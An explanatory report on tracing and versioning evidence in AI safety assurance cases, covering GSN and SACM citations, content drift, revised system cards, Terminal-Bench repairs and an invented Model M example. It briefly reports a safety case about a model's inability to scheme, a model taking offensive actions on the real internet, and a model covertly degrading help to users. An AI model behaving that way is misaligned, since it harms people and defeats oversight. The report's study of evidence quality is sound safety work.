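# Traceability and Immutable Versioning of Evidence in AI Safety Assurance Cases

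## What is an assurance case, and what is an item of evidence?

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. When the property is safety, engineers usually call the argument a safety case. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, and since about 2024 some companies that build the most capable AI models have written them too.

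Nearly all the evidence in an AI assurance case is computer files: test scores, logs, records of what a model did, and reports about any of these. Files are easy to copy, edit and replace, often under the same name. Checking the case therefore depends on traceability, the ability to follow recorded links in either direction between a claim, its evidence and whatever produced that evidence.

### Claim, argument, evidence, context

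A much-cited definition of a safety case comes from the UK's Defence Standard 00-56. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes it as requiring the argument to establish acceptable safety "for a specific application in a specific operating environment". Evidence that a model is safe for summarising office documents therefore does little to show that the same model is safe with access to a company's servers.

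A common layout for AI cases is Claims–Arguments–Evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 112 studies, defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object, for instance that a model lacks some harmful capability. Evidence establishes facts that bear on the claim, and the argument is the rule for inferring the claim from the evidence. In all but the smallest cases, the author repeatedly splits the top claim into subclaims until evidence can support each one directly. The resulting tree can be drawn in several notations.

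An assurance case can easily leave out the argument that connects its evidence to its claims. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point to a published AI template that puts evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no reasoning between them. The reader has to guess why a low score on some tests should mean the system poses no such risk in the real world.

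Context is easy to leave vague. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI systems with physical bodies, says the top claim should identify the system and model versions, the tasks, the tools, the operating domain, who holds authority over the system, and what level of risk is acceptable.

### From nuclear plants to AI models

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Regulators were moving from writing detailed rules to setting goals, and the operator, who knew the plant, would choose how to meet them and argue that the chosen means were good enough. Habli and colleagues recount how other industries followed after disasters: offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion, the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

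One weakness of this arrangement is that the party seeking approval also selects and produces the evidence. The review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006 identified another, which is that a safety case can become paperwork that does little for safety. AI developers are borrowing a respected method, but there is little measured evidence of its results. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, acknowledge that industries have adopted them because they look sensible, not because anyone has shown conclusively that they work.

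A few companies have taken the borrowing furthest. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a safety case before the external release of any model that has reached a "critical capability level", meaning a level at which it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. A model below that level needs none, so the tests that place it there matter a great deal. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. These reports function as assurance cases because, for each model in scope, they have to document the evaluations and their results, and then reason from them to an overall level of risk.

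By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published frameworks of this general kind, more than double the number a year earlier, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The frameworks have since become fuller, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that some still lacked quantitative thresholds or genuinely independent audits. Developers also still do much of the testing internally, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026).

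Feakins and colleagues make a deeper criticism, which is that the AI cases they surveyed mostly present a model as safe because the developer looked for problems at release and found none. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, with testing as one step among many. Whether or not the criticism is fair to the whole field, a case of this kind relies heavily on test results, and on the reader being able to tell exactly which tests were run on exactly which system.

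Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) had six people review it for about a day a week over three months. They praise the case as unusually explicit, but they could not determine whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or the model together with its memory, tools and guardrails. They also could not determine whether "internal deployment" meant deployment to a few teams or to all of Google, which has some 185,000 employees, or what observation would make the case invalid.

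### What serves as evidence

Lee and colleagues sort AI evidence into seven families: empirical testing, comparison with a baseline, quantitative risk models, expert judgement, formal proof, operational data, and mechanistic evidence about how a model works internally. In the studies they read, claims most often rest on testing.

In a capability test, a program called the harness runs the model on a set of tasks, and a part of the harness called the grader scores the results. In red-teaming, which is less structured, people or other models try to get past the safeguards with role-play, misleading instructions or repetition, and then write up what worked.

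Transcripts, the full records of what the model received and what it did, underlie both. They let an outsider check an analysis as well as read it. Anthropic published one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took offensive actions on the real internet while repeatedly stating that it believed it was in a simulation. But a transcript can support a claim only after somebody has read it. According to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, the earliest incident of this sort happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for roughly three months, until the company began reviewing its evaluation transcripts on 23 July.

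Interpretability results come from studying a model's internal activity. Anthropic used several such methods to investigate the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.6 and describes them in the model's system card, the document a developer issues with a model to describe its testing.

Monitoring logs record what happens once a model is in use, and they can overturn what testing suggested. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, and it downgraded its February safety verdict. Such evidence is rare in the literature. At most a tenth of the studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed tie claims to monitoring in operation.

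Outside reviews are evidence about the quality of other evidence. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on whether Anthropic's models could automate research. That part relied partly on a survey about how people at the company used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse to reveal much about risk. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

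### Many parts, short life

A test score describes how a model performed in a particular set-up. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating whole AI systems, includes a register of evidence that records the configuration behind each item: the model, prompts, tools, permissions, retrieval sources, memory, workflow, data, and control and monitoring arrangements. Changing any of these may change the test score. Each part is digital, has its own history of edits, and is often controlled by a different team or company.

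The parts also change quickly. Aircraft software stays frozen after certification, as Lee and colleagues observe, but AI developers keep retraining and adjusting their models, sometimes without telling the businesses that build on them.

Even Risk Reports can be out of date when they are published. Anthropic's policy allows up to 30 days between the end of the period a report covers and its publication. The August 2026 report took the full 30 days, covering the company's models to 15 July and coming out on 14 August. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a new model, Claude Opus 5, came out between those dates, on 24 July. Its safety reasoning relies partly on an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Three weeks later, the company raised its broad estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to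 "low", as reported in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). None of this was improper, and the system card accurately records Anthropic's view in July.

### Names, things and versions

An *artifact* is a concrete object such as a report, dataset, log, program or weight file (which holds the numbers a model has learned). An *evidence item* is one or more artifacts that an author cites to support a claim.

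An *identifier* is the name used in a citation, and its *referent* is the thing it names. A *version* is one fixed state of an artifact that changes over time. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, so a citation of "the Responsible Scaling Policy" with no version number or date could refer to any of them. Smaller differences are harder to spot. Anthropic's risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview exists in two copies, and the overall assessment of risk begins on page 56 of the earlier copy and page 57 of the later one. METR avoided this problem with its own review by publishing an "original" and an "updated" text side by side and recommending the original.

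A *digest* is a short, fixed-length string that a cryptographic hash function computes from an artifact's bytes. If the bytes change, in practice the digest changes too, so comparing digests can show that two copies differ even if they have the same name.

### Model M, an invented case

In this invented example, a developer wants to release Model M. The developer has committed not to release M without extra safeguards if M can solve 20% or more of the tasks in a hazardous-capability benchmark, a fixed set of 200 tasks that stand in for steps in a dangerous project. On version 1.0 of the benchmark, M solves 18 tasks (9%), below the threshold of 40.

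The developer writes a short assurance case for the claim that M is below the 20% threshold. As evidence, the developer cites an evaluation report, the 200 transcripts (one per task), the version of the grader that scored them, and the name of the model, "M".

A reviewer opens the case some months later. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a paper on validating AI agents, describes the reviewer's job as reconstructing what claim someone made, which evidence supported it, and whether that evidence was still valid at the time of the decision. For Model M, the reviewer must answer four questions.

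1. *Is this the same artifact?* The report and transcripts in the folder today may or may not be the ones the developer relied on. Someone may have corrected a typing error in the report, or rerun a dozen tasks and saved the new transcripts over the old.
2. *Who made it, and how?* The developer's own staff may have run the test, or an outside laboratory. The harness may have given M one attempt at each task or ten, which could easily move the score.
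3. *Does it describe the present system?* The name "M" may now pick out a model that the developer has trained further since the test, or the same model with a web browser attached.
4. *Does it support the claim?* The grader may have failed correct answers. If it did so on 22 tasks, M was at the threshold all along. And the 200 tasks may be a poor stand-in for the danger that the threshold is there to catch.

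Answering one of these questions well does little to answer the others. Every transcript could match its original byte for byte but date from before the developer updated M last week. A reputable laboratory could have tested the current model with a grader that could not recognise a right answer. METR's objections to the Anthropic survey were all about how well it supported the claim. Nobody had tampered with the survey or hidden where it came from, and a perfect record of its origins would not have made the sample any larger. A claim can still be true when one item of evidence for it is weak. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, based on other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

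## How does an assurance case cite its evidence?

The reviewer of Model M can answer the four questions only as far as the citations allow. If the case cites only "the evaluation report", the reviewer has to rely on someone's memory to tell whether today's file is the original. How much a citation contains depends partly on the author's care and partly on the notation, because each notation has different fields for the author to fill in.

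### A circle with a line of text

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a widely used way of drawing an assurance case. The third version of the Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) is the current definition. Authors draw claims as boxes called goals and evidence as circles called solutions. Four other kinds of node contain context, assumptions, justifications and the strategy for splitting one goal into several. Each node has an identifier and a line of text.

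In GSN, the Model M case could consist of a goal G1 ("M solves fewer than 20% of the benchmark tasks") with an arrow to a solution Sn1 ("M evaluation report"). The solution is drawn as a circle, which only refers to evidence stored elsewhere. The label Sn1 identifies the circle, so the developer could swap in a different report without changing the label.

One open-source program for drawing GSN diagrams requires only a line of text for each node, but its documentation suggests a way to find evidence that isn't under configuration management, meaning that nobody controls which version is official. The user keeps a separate list of the items that are, and a short command prints every solution missing from it. The command only compares lines of text, so it doesn't detect when a report has changed but its title hasn't.

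Claims–Arguments–Evidence (CAE), the layout common in AI cases, has an evidence node that serves much the same purpose as GSN's solution. Wei, Kelly and colleagues (2019), in *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, argue that neither language can link evidence to a case so that software can reason about whether the case still holds. They were promoting a rival they had helped write, though they had also originated GSN. Their complaint still seems fair, because a program can't work out, as a person can, what "M evaluation report" probably means.

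### Three objects in place of one

The competing standard is the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), from the Object Management Group (OMG), which publishes software standards. A metamodel specifies which kinds of object a case may contain and how they may connect, so that different programs can exchange cases. According to OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026), the version to follow is still 2.3, from October 2023. A beta of version 2.4 came out in September 2026 for information only.

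A citation in OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, v2.3* takes three objects:

- An *Artifact* describes the report itself.
- An *ArtifactReference* brings the report into the argument.
- An *AssertedEvidence* link runs from the reference to a claim.

Keeping these apart lets an author use one report as evidence for or against several claims. M's report supports the claim that M is below the threshold, but it also counts against any claim that M has no hazardous capability, since M solved 18 tasks. For the second use, the author adds another link and sets its `isCounter` flag, which marks the report as counter-evidence.

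OMG warns that declaring the link "is itself an assertion on behalf of the user". The arrow in the Model M case therefore records that the developer believes the report helps to establish the claim. A program can confirm that the arrow starts at an ArtifactReference, because a formal rule in the standard requires this, but an irrelevant document would also satisfy the rule if it were correctly referenced. The introduction to OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2018), the edition that set up the present design, states that representing an argument is different from having a valid one, and that the standard does not cover whether anyone else should accept the argument.

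Since the link is an object in its own right, an author can attach things to it. One is a description of the reasoning, and another is a further claim about how much confidence the link deserves. GSN's vocabulary is narrower here. The Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Metamodel Specification* (2021) notes that in GSN the word "element" covers only the nodes, whereas SACM counts the relationships as elements too. (GSN does have an extension for attaching arguments about confidence.)

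A developer could use the description of the reasoning to supply the argument that Feakins and colleagues found missing from a published AI template. SACM makes this description optional, so an author can leave the argument out of a SACM case as well.

### Fields that may stay empty

The Artifact object has two fields of its own, version and date, and OMG marks both as optional. The version field takes any text, so "1.0", "final" and "final-2" are all acceptable. The address goes in a separate object called a Resource, as a file path or a web link. Authors can add further objects for:

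- events in the artifact's life, such as its creation, modification or revocation
- the activity that produced it, with start and end times
- the technique used
- the people, organisations and tools that took part
- properties of the artifact, such as whether a test passed.

A developer who filled in all of these would largely show who made the evidence and how. But an ArtifactReference may point to any number of artifacts, including none, so a valid SACM case can give as little detail about its evidence as a GSN circle does.

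None of these fields is for a digest. Authors can add one using OMG's general-purpose "tagged value", a label and a value that can go on any element. But one author might label it "sha256" and another "checksum", and a program that receives both cases has no standard way to identify either as a digest or match it to its file.

In 2011, Samuel Redwine of the research organisation MITRE asked how an element in a case links to the actual artifact. OMG's *SACM 1.0b2 FTF*, a list of issues and their resolutions, answered that the link is made by giving a location, but also raised the question of how to characterise the artifact's identity separately from its address. The distinction matters for files because a reader can use an address to find a file, but can't tell from the address whether it is the same file the author saw.

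Redwine also asked how to cite part of an artifact. OMG rejected the request, saying an author could create a separate artifact for the part or use tagged values. In January 2026 Robert Martin, also of MITRE, reported the same gap in version 2.3 in an entry in OMG's *SACM 2.4 RTF*. He added that the date field was not properly defined. Version 2.3 describes it as the date the artifact was created, which for the third version of a report could mean the day someone started the first draft or the day the third version came out.

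The proposals for version 2.4 address both complaints. OMG's *Transformation from SACM 2.3 to SACM 2.4* renames the date as a version release date and adds two fields, one for the address of an external document and one for a place inside it. Neither new field holds a digest, and all three fields are optional in the OMG draft. The draft allows several addresses for one document, listed in order of preference, which should all lead to the same document. A reader could check this in seconds with a digest, but otherwise has to compare the copies.

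The field that gives a location within a document has a similar weakness. If two copies of a document have different page numbers, as copies of Anthropic's Mythos Preview report do, a page reference is correct only for a reader who has the copy that was cited.

SACM's structure helps only if authors fill in its fields and their software keeps them, and there is some doubt about how much people use it. In 2014, de la Vara's *Current and Necessary Insights into SACM* reviewed 28 publications on the first version and found only one with a realistic and reasonably detailed example. Five years later, Wei and colleagues found that several tools advertising SACM support still supported the old version 1.0.

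### Following the links forwards and backwards

A reviewer usually starts at the claim and works down. For Model M, the reviewer goes from the claim to the report, then to the test run that produced the report, and then to the model, tasks, harness and grader used in that run.

The developer will sometimes also need to trace from an artifact to the claims that depend on it. If an engineer discovers that version 1.0 of the grader rejects correct answers when M writes them in an unusual format, the developer urgently needs to find every claim that depends on that grader. Each relationship in SACM has a source and a target, so a program can follow it in either direction. In this case, the program would go from the grader to the run, the report and every claim that cites the report. If the case contains only titles and web links, somebody has to open each report and look for a mention of the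 grader.

Backward tracing works only if somebody recorded the links. If the author described the report as an artifact but never mentioned the grader, a search for the grader finds nothing. This empty result is dangerous because it looks the same as the result for a grader that no claim depends on.

Searching across several cases is also difficult because, in the 2018 edition, OMG requires an element's identifier to be unique only within one model. Two teams that build their cases separately can therefore cite the same report under unrelated identifiers, and a program comparing the cases could not tell from the identifiers that the reports are the same. If both teams had recorded a digest of the report, the digests would match wherever their copies were identical.

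### What AI developers' citations let a reader recover

To check a test result properly, an outsider needs to know the exact model, the test version, the grader and the raw results. In published AI assurance cases, even the exact model can be hard to identify.

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro names the model, but readers can't identify the exact system from it. Barrett and colleagues' reviewers could not tell whether the name covered the model's tools and guardrails. A reader would still not know exactly which system was tested, even with precise details of the test and grader.

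Anthropic's documents offer better access to raw results in at least one place, the published transcript of Claude Mythos 5's actions on the real internet. The company's staff survey on automating research shows why such detail matters. METR found a miscounted answer in the survey that a reader with only the totals could not have found.

A case may also cite another assessment as evidence, which makes the date of that assessment important. The system card for Claude Opus 5 relies partly on Anthropic's assessment of an earlier model, and the company raised its broader risk estimate three weeks after the card came out. An undated citation of "Anthropic's risk assessment" would have led readers in July and late August to different conclusions.

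Templates could help, since authors tend to fill in the blanks a template gives them. The seven families of evidence that Lee and colleagues describe would help an author decide what kind of evidence to look for, but they wouldn't help a reader find a particular item, because "empirical testing" describes both M's original run and a later rerun. The register of evidence in *R-BED* comes closer to what a reader needs, because it records the configuration behind each item.

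### Model M, cited twice

A busy developer might cite the evidence as "Evaluation report for M", with a link to a shared folder. A reader can check that the link works and that the folder contains something with that title.

A full record of the same evidence might look like this.

| Field | Entry for Model M | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Title, version 1.2, release date | Whether the folder now holds a later version |
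| Report digest | Digest of the report file | Whether this copy matches the cited one exactly |
| Addresses | The shared folder and an archive | Whether a copy survives if one link breaks |
| Model | Digest of the weight file; system prompt; settings; no tools | Whether the present system matches the one on record |
| Benchmark | Release 1.0, 200 tasks, digest of the task file | Whether anyone has since changed the tasks |
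| Harness | Version and digest; one attempt per task | Whether a rerun uses the same procedure |
| Grader | Version and digest of its code | Whether the same grader gives the same scores again |
| Raw results | Manifest of 200 transcripts, with a digest for each | Whether any transcript is missing or different |
| Origin | Who ran the test, and when | Whom to ask, and whether the run came before the latest update |
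| Claim and reasoning | "M is below 20%", because it solved 18 of 200 tasks | Whether the result meets the stated threshold, and whether the reasoning is any good |

The manifest is a list of files with their versions or digests. Without it, a reader who finds 200 transcripts in the folder can't tell whether they are the original 200 or include some from a later run.

Several of the fields are more useful together. A reader with the transcripts and the grader's code can rescore the answers and check whether the total is still 18. They might also find, from reading the transcripts, that the grader rejected correct answers. A reader with only the transcripts could find those mistakes too, but could not tell whether the grader made them or somebody miscopied the scores.

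If the developer could add only one field to the bare citation, the best choice would probably be the model. An expert can rescore old transcripts with a better grader, and the transcripts may show which tasks M received. But no one can tell from a score of 18 out of 200 which weight file produced it, and after a few more rounds of training, perhaps nobody will remember.

Even with the full record, only the developer or an auditor with access to M's weight file can compare its digest with the one on record. A match would show that the current file is the one the developer recorded, but not that the harness loaded it on the day of the test. Readers also have to rely on the developer's word that there was "one attempt per task", although they can look for signs of extra attempts in the transcripts.

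## How can a cited document or benchmark result change under the same name?

The full record for Model M describes the evidence as it stood when the developer cited it. A reviewer who follows the same titles and working links months later may see different evidence, for one of three reasons.

- *The bytes have changed.* Somebody corrected the report or saved a new one over it, and the old link now leads to the new file.
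- *The bytes are the same, but their context has changed.* The report still gives a score of 18 out of 200, but the benchmark's maintainers have replaced some of the tasks, or the developer has reworded the threshold.
- *The bytes are the same, but somebody has found a defect.* The grader was rejecting correct answers all along, and nobody knew.

Comparing digests reveals changed bytes but not a changed context or a defect. A change of context leaves the old result correct for the original question, but a newly discovered defect may mean the result was never a valid answer to it.

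### Web pages that drift

Much of the public evidence about AI models is on ordinary web pages. *Scholarly Context Adrift* (Jones, Van de Sompel et al., 2016), a study of how stable such pages are, distinguishes link rot, where a page disappears, from content drift, where the page remains but no longer matches what the author cited. Drift is harder to notice because the page still loads normally, without the error message a dead link produces.

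"Scholarly Context Adrift" (Jones et al., 2016) examines about 1.06 million web references in scientific, technical and medical articles published between 1997 and 2012. To establish what each author had seen, the researchers searched 19 web archives for a copy of the page from just before the article came out and another from just after. If the text of the two copies matched perfectly on four measures of similarity, they took it as the text the author had cited. About 30% of the references passed this test. In August 2015 they were able to compare the archived text with the live page for 241,091 references, and the text had changed for 184,065 (76%).

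That figure counts small edits as well as large ones, and many of the references were to pages that nobody expects to stay the same. The most common was the home page of R, a statistics program. By a looser standard, an average similarity above 80 out of 100, about 60 to 70% of the pages cited in 2012 were still close to the original three years later. Other researchers judged the links in US Supreme Court opinions by hand and found drift in about half. But the method of Jones and colleagues leaves out any page that changed between the two archived copies, so it probably misses some of the fastest-changing pages.

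Institutional archives are not always safer. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (Macgregor and Davidson, 2025) found that over a fifth of European research repositories were dead. Some of these had moved to a new address without redirecting readers from the old one.

### A launch post with three sets of figures

OpenAI published a blog post announcing its model GPT-6 Astra shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September 2026. The post came down and returned later that afternoon with different numbers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared copies the Internet Archive saved that day with the live page as it appeared the following evening.

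| Figure in the post | First copy, 2:23 p.m. | After republication | Evening of 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI's previous model), hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic), FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's version of ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

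Astra's score on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, stayed at 97.6%, while Fable 5.1's reported score fell and then partly recovered. Astra's lead doubled from 9.8 points to 19.6 within about three hours, and was 14.6 the next evening. On a healthcare benchmark, by contrast, OpenAI raised the scores of two Anthropic models by between one and two points.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact saved state of the model, the harness and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the figures would be its best estimate of how the available models perform. The company was also considering whether to restore the 5.5% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. It would not say why it had withdrawn the post, except that the reason was unrelated to the benchmark figures.

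Most of this is plausible. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are common because the test set-up is often still shifting in the final days before a launch. But Fable 5.1's fall of almost ten points is more than "a few". Outsiders also can't tell whether the change in the hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2% is noise. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, pointed out that Astra's system card doesn't state how many items the test contains.

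Suppose an assurance case had claimed that Astra's hallucination rate was below 3% and cited this post. The post supported the claim after its republication on 3 September, but not at 2:23 that afternoon or on the following evening. Dating the citation wouldn't have helped, because both figures appeared on the same day. Forlini could reconstruct the sequence only because the Internet Archive had saved the page at least six times in three hours, and few pages are saved that often.

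### Anthropic's corrected cards

When Anthropic corrects a system card, it adds a changelog on the second page. Four of its documents from April to June 2026 have one, with entries ranging from spelling fixes to substantive changes.

The card for Claude Mythos Preview came out on 7 April. The next day Anthropic removed a quotation attributed to the model that had come from an older one, Claude Opus 4.6. It also corrected the card's account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside organisation that had assessed the model's welfare. That account had become out of date when Eleos revised its report, so anyone who had already cited the card for those findings had repeated the error.

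On 10 April, Anthropic revised its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the same model. One change clarified that red-teaming had covered a key component of the system for monitoring training, rather than the full system. Readers of the earlier wording could easily have thought the evidence was broader than it was. On 3 June, Anthropic revised the description of tests with several agents working together in the card for Claude Opus 4.8, replacing "a 1M token limit" with "an unlimited token budget". Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The changelog lists no change to the scores, but a reader would now understand them differently.

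The card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, changed the most. In the original version of 9 June, Anthropic said that Fable 5 would give less effective help with building frontier language models, and that users would not be able to see when this happened. Willison (2026), a software developer, quoted the passage on his blog the next day. The methods for limiting this help included altering the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal activity, and Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that researchers objected loudly.

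On 11 June, Anthropic changed both the safeguard and its description. Such requests would now go to a Claude Opus model, and users of the company's apps would receive a notice. Developers connecting directly would get a refusal with a reason, unless they had arranged a fallback. The original card may have described the launch-day safeguards accurately, but anyone who tested Fable 5 on 10 June tested a system with different safeguards from those the revised card describes under the same name. This can happen with any model that its provider hosts.

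The same revision corrected the name on several charts of results from "Mythos" to "Fable". A further revision on 25 June changed the alignment risk in the executive summary from "low" to "very low". The body of the 11 June version, which survives in a third party's copy, already said "very low" (Anthropic, 2026). The two phrases are separate ratings, as the company's move from one to the other in August shows, so a case that quoted the 11 June summary would have understated Anthropic's confidence.

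The 25 June changelog also withdrew the description of a grading change on the BenchCAD benchmark, because Anthropic had not yet made that change when it ran the reported tests. The changelog gives the section as 8.15.4, but the card's table of contents lists BenchCAD under 8.16.4.

The later versions still have 9 June 2026 on the cover, so a citation with the correct title, publisher and cover date fits any version.

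### Are the old versions still there?

The 7 April and 10 April texts of the Alignment Risk Update have separate web addresses, as do the 11 June and 25 June versions of the Fable 5 card, so Anthropic appears to upload each revision as a new file. Old files may not all stay online, however, and the changelogs don't link to the versions they replace. To compare two versions, a reader must have saved the old address or find someone else's copy.

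The version a reader reaches also depends on which link the author copied. Anthropic's developer documentation gives short addresses for several older cards but a long file address for the Claude 4 card. A short address can lead to a new file after a card is revised. The short address for the Fable 5 card redirects to the published PDF, according to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page by Bike4Mind, a software company that keeps its own copy of the card.

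The long addresses contain 40 characters, all digits or letters from a to f, which is how a digest from SHA-1, an older hash function, usually looks. The hosting is also circumstantial evidence for SHA-1. Anthropic's cards link to several files hosted by Sanity, a content-management company whose *Asset CDN* documentation states that file addresses include a SHA-1 digest of the contents, so an edited file always gets a new address.

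The strings are therefore plausibly content hashes, but this evidence can't prove it. The cards' addresses don't follow Sanity's usual pattern, and a random string of 40 such characters would look the same. Sanity also offers a type of address that stays constant when the file behind it changes. A reader could check any one card by downloading it, computing its SHA-1 digest and comparing the digest with the string in the address. Until someone does, the string is useful only as a version label.

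### The same threshold in new words

A threshold's definition can change while the reports that cite it stay the same. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold marks the point at which a model could help people develop novel chemical or biological weapons. The Opus 4.8 card gives two definitions of it. Under version 3.1 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, the test was whether a model could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. In version 3.3, the test is whether a model could substitute for scarce human experts, so that a well-resourced team would no longer need to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

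Anthropic regards this as a clarification and believes its arguments about earlier models would work under either wording. That may well be right for those models, but it is less clear for Mythos 5. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below CB-2 under the new definition, while acknowledging that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That comes close to the old wording, although the old definition also required potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19, and the new one requires only comparable damage. The phrase "does not cross CB-2" therefore means somewhat different things in the April and June cards.

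### Terminal-Bench, before and after repair

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that an AI agent carries out by typing commands into a computer, such as cracking the password of an archive or speeding up a database query. Before release, its makers had people and language models review the tasks and look for ways to cheat on them, but within months its public trackers had more than 50 open reports of defective tasks.

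Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited all 89. AI agents collected user reports, task files and records of past runs, proposed a diagnosis and a repair for each suspect task, and checked whether the reference solution still worked. Human maintainers made the final decisions. They revised 28 tasks, nearly a third of the benchmark, and released the result as Terminal-Bench 2.1. The 28 tasks had three kinds of defect, and some tasks had more than one:

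- In 16 tasks, the instructions and the grader disagreed. One grader required the agent to leave a database file identical to the last byte, which the instructions had never mentioned.
- In 12 tasks, something outside the benchmark had changed since release, such as a software package or a website.
- In 8 tasks, the environment was at fault, typically because it allowed too little time, memory or disk space for even a correct solution to run reliably.

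The 12 tasks that depended on outside software are examples of changed context, because the package a task downloads can change even if the task file doesn't. Most disagreements between a task's instructions and its grader are defects that nobody had noticed. Some become apparent only when models improve enough to find correct solutions that the task's author never thought of.

To see how much the repairs mattered, Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents, each a model paired with a harness, on both versions. Individual scores moved by up to 12 percentage points and leaderboard positions by up to three places. The straight line that best fits the results is:

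score on 2.1 = 2.1 + 1.04 × score on 2.0

An agent that scored 60% on the old version would therefore score about 64.5% on the new one. But Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's own harness scored more than 7 points above the line, and the two weakest agents, which had scored below 40%, did worse than before. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so removing an unfair obstacle did little for agents that could rarely solve them anyway.

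The changes to individual tasks were much larger. The average pass rate on one programming task rose from 5% to 80%. Five such tasks, all starting at 15% or less, account for about 63% of the total change across the 28. Pass rates rose on 17 tasks, fell on 10 and stayed the same on one. The largest fall, from 53% to 37%, was on a task whose broken environment had led the grader to accept wrong answers.

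The ranking of the agents survived well. Spearman's ρ, which measures how closely two rankings agree, was 0.958, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.881 to 0.979. If there are no ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

n is the number of agents and d is the number of places an agent moved. With 19 agents, a value of 0.958 means the squares of the moves add up to about 48, so a typical agent moved one or two places.

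This is reassuring for somebody choosing between agents, but it has little bearing on an assurance case that uses a threshold. If the repairs had added 12 points to every agent's score, ρ would have been exactly 1, yet an agent that had scored 10% would have risen above a 20% threshold.

Version 2.1 is not definitive either. About 43% of the tasks that the auditing agents flagged were not repaired, and the agents missed 29% of the tasks that were. In tasks from another benchmark collection, human reviewers found defects that the agents had missed, including a wrong reference answer. Tasks can also be repaired in different ways. The Chinese AI company Z.ai had already published its own corrected version of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which changed instructions to match the graders. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the grader, on the grounds that telling an agent what the grader expects gives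 away part of the solution.

Even under the same version number, a benchmark result can change with the harness and time limit. At the standard time limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in the company's own harness than in the benchmark's default one. Buchanan and colleagues closed most of that gap by extending the time limit to as much as 32 times the original.

Readers can easily miss a change of version. Anthropic reported results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in its April card for Mythos Preview, and on 2.1 in its cards for Opus 4.8 in May and Fable 5 in June. A reader who compared the scores under the heading "Terminal-Bench" could mistake the effect of repairs to the benchmark for a difference between the models. Buchanan and colleagues want every release to have a version number, a digest for each task and a public list of changes.

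### Model M at 9% and at 22%

Suppose the maintainers of Model M's benchmark carry out a similar audit. They find that the grader rejected correct answers in unusual formats and that some tasks depended on a file that was no longer available. They fix both problems and publish release 1.1. The developer reruns M with the same weights and settings, and M now solves 44 of the 200 tasks, or 22%, which puts it over the threshold.

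The old report and all 200 transcripts are unchanged, and their digests still match those in the assurance case. It is also still true that M solved 18 tasks on release 1.0, according to the grader used at the time. But the developer cited the report to show that M is below the 20% threshold, and that claim no longer holds, so under its own commitment the developer can't release M without extra safeguards.

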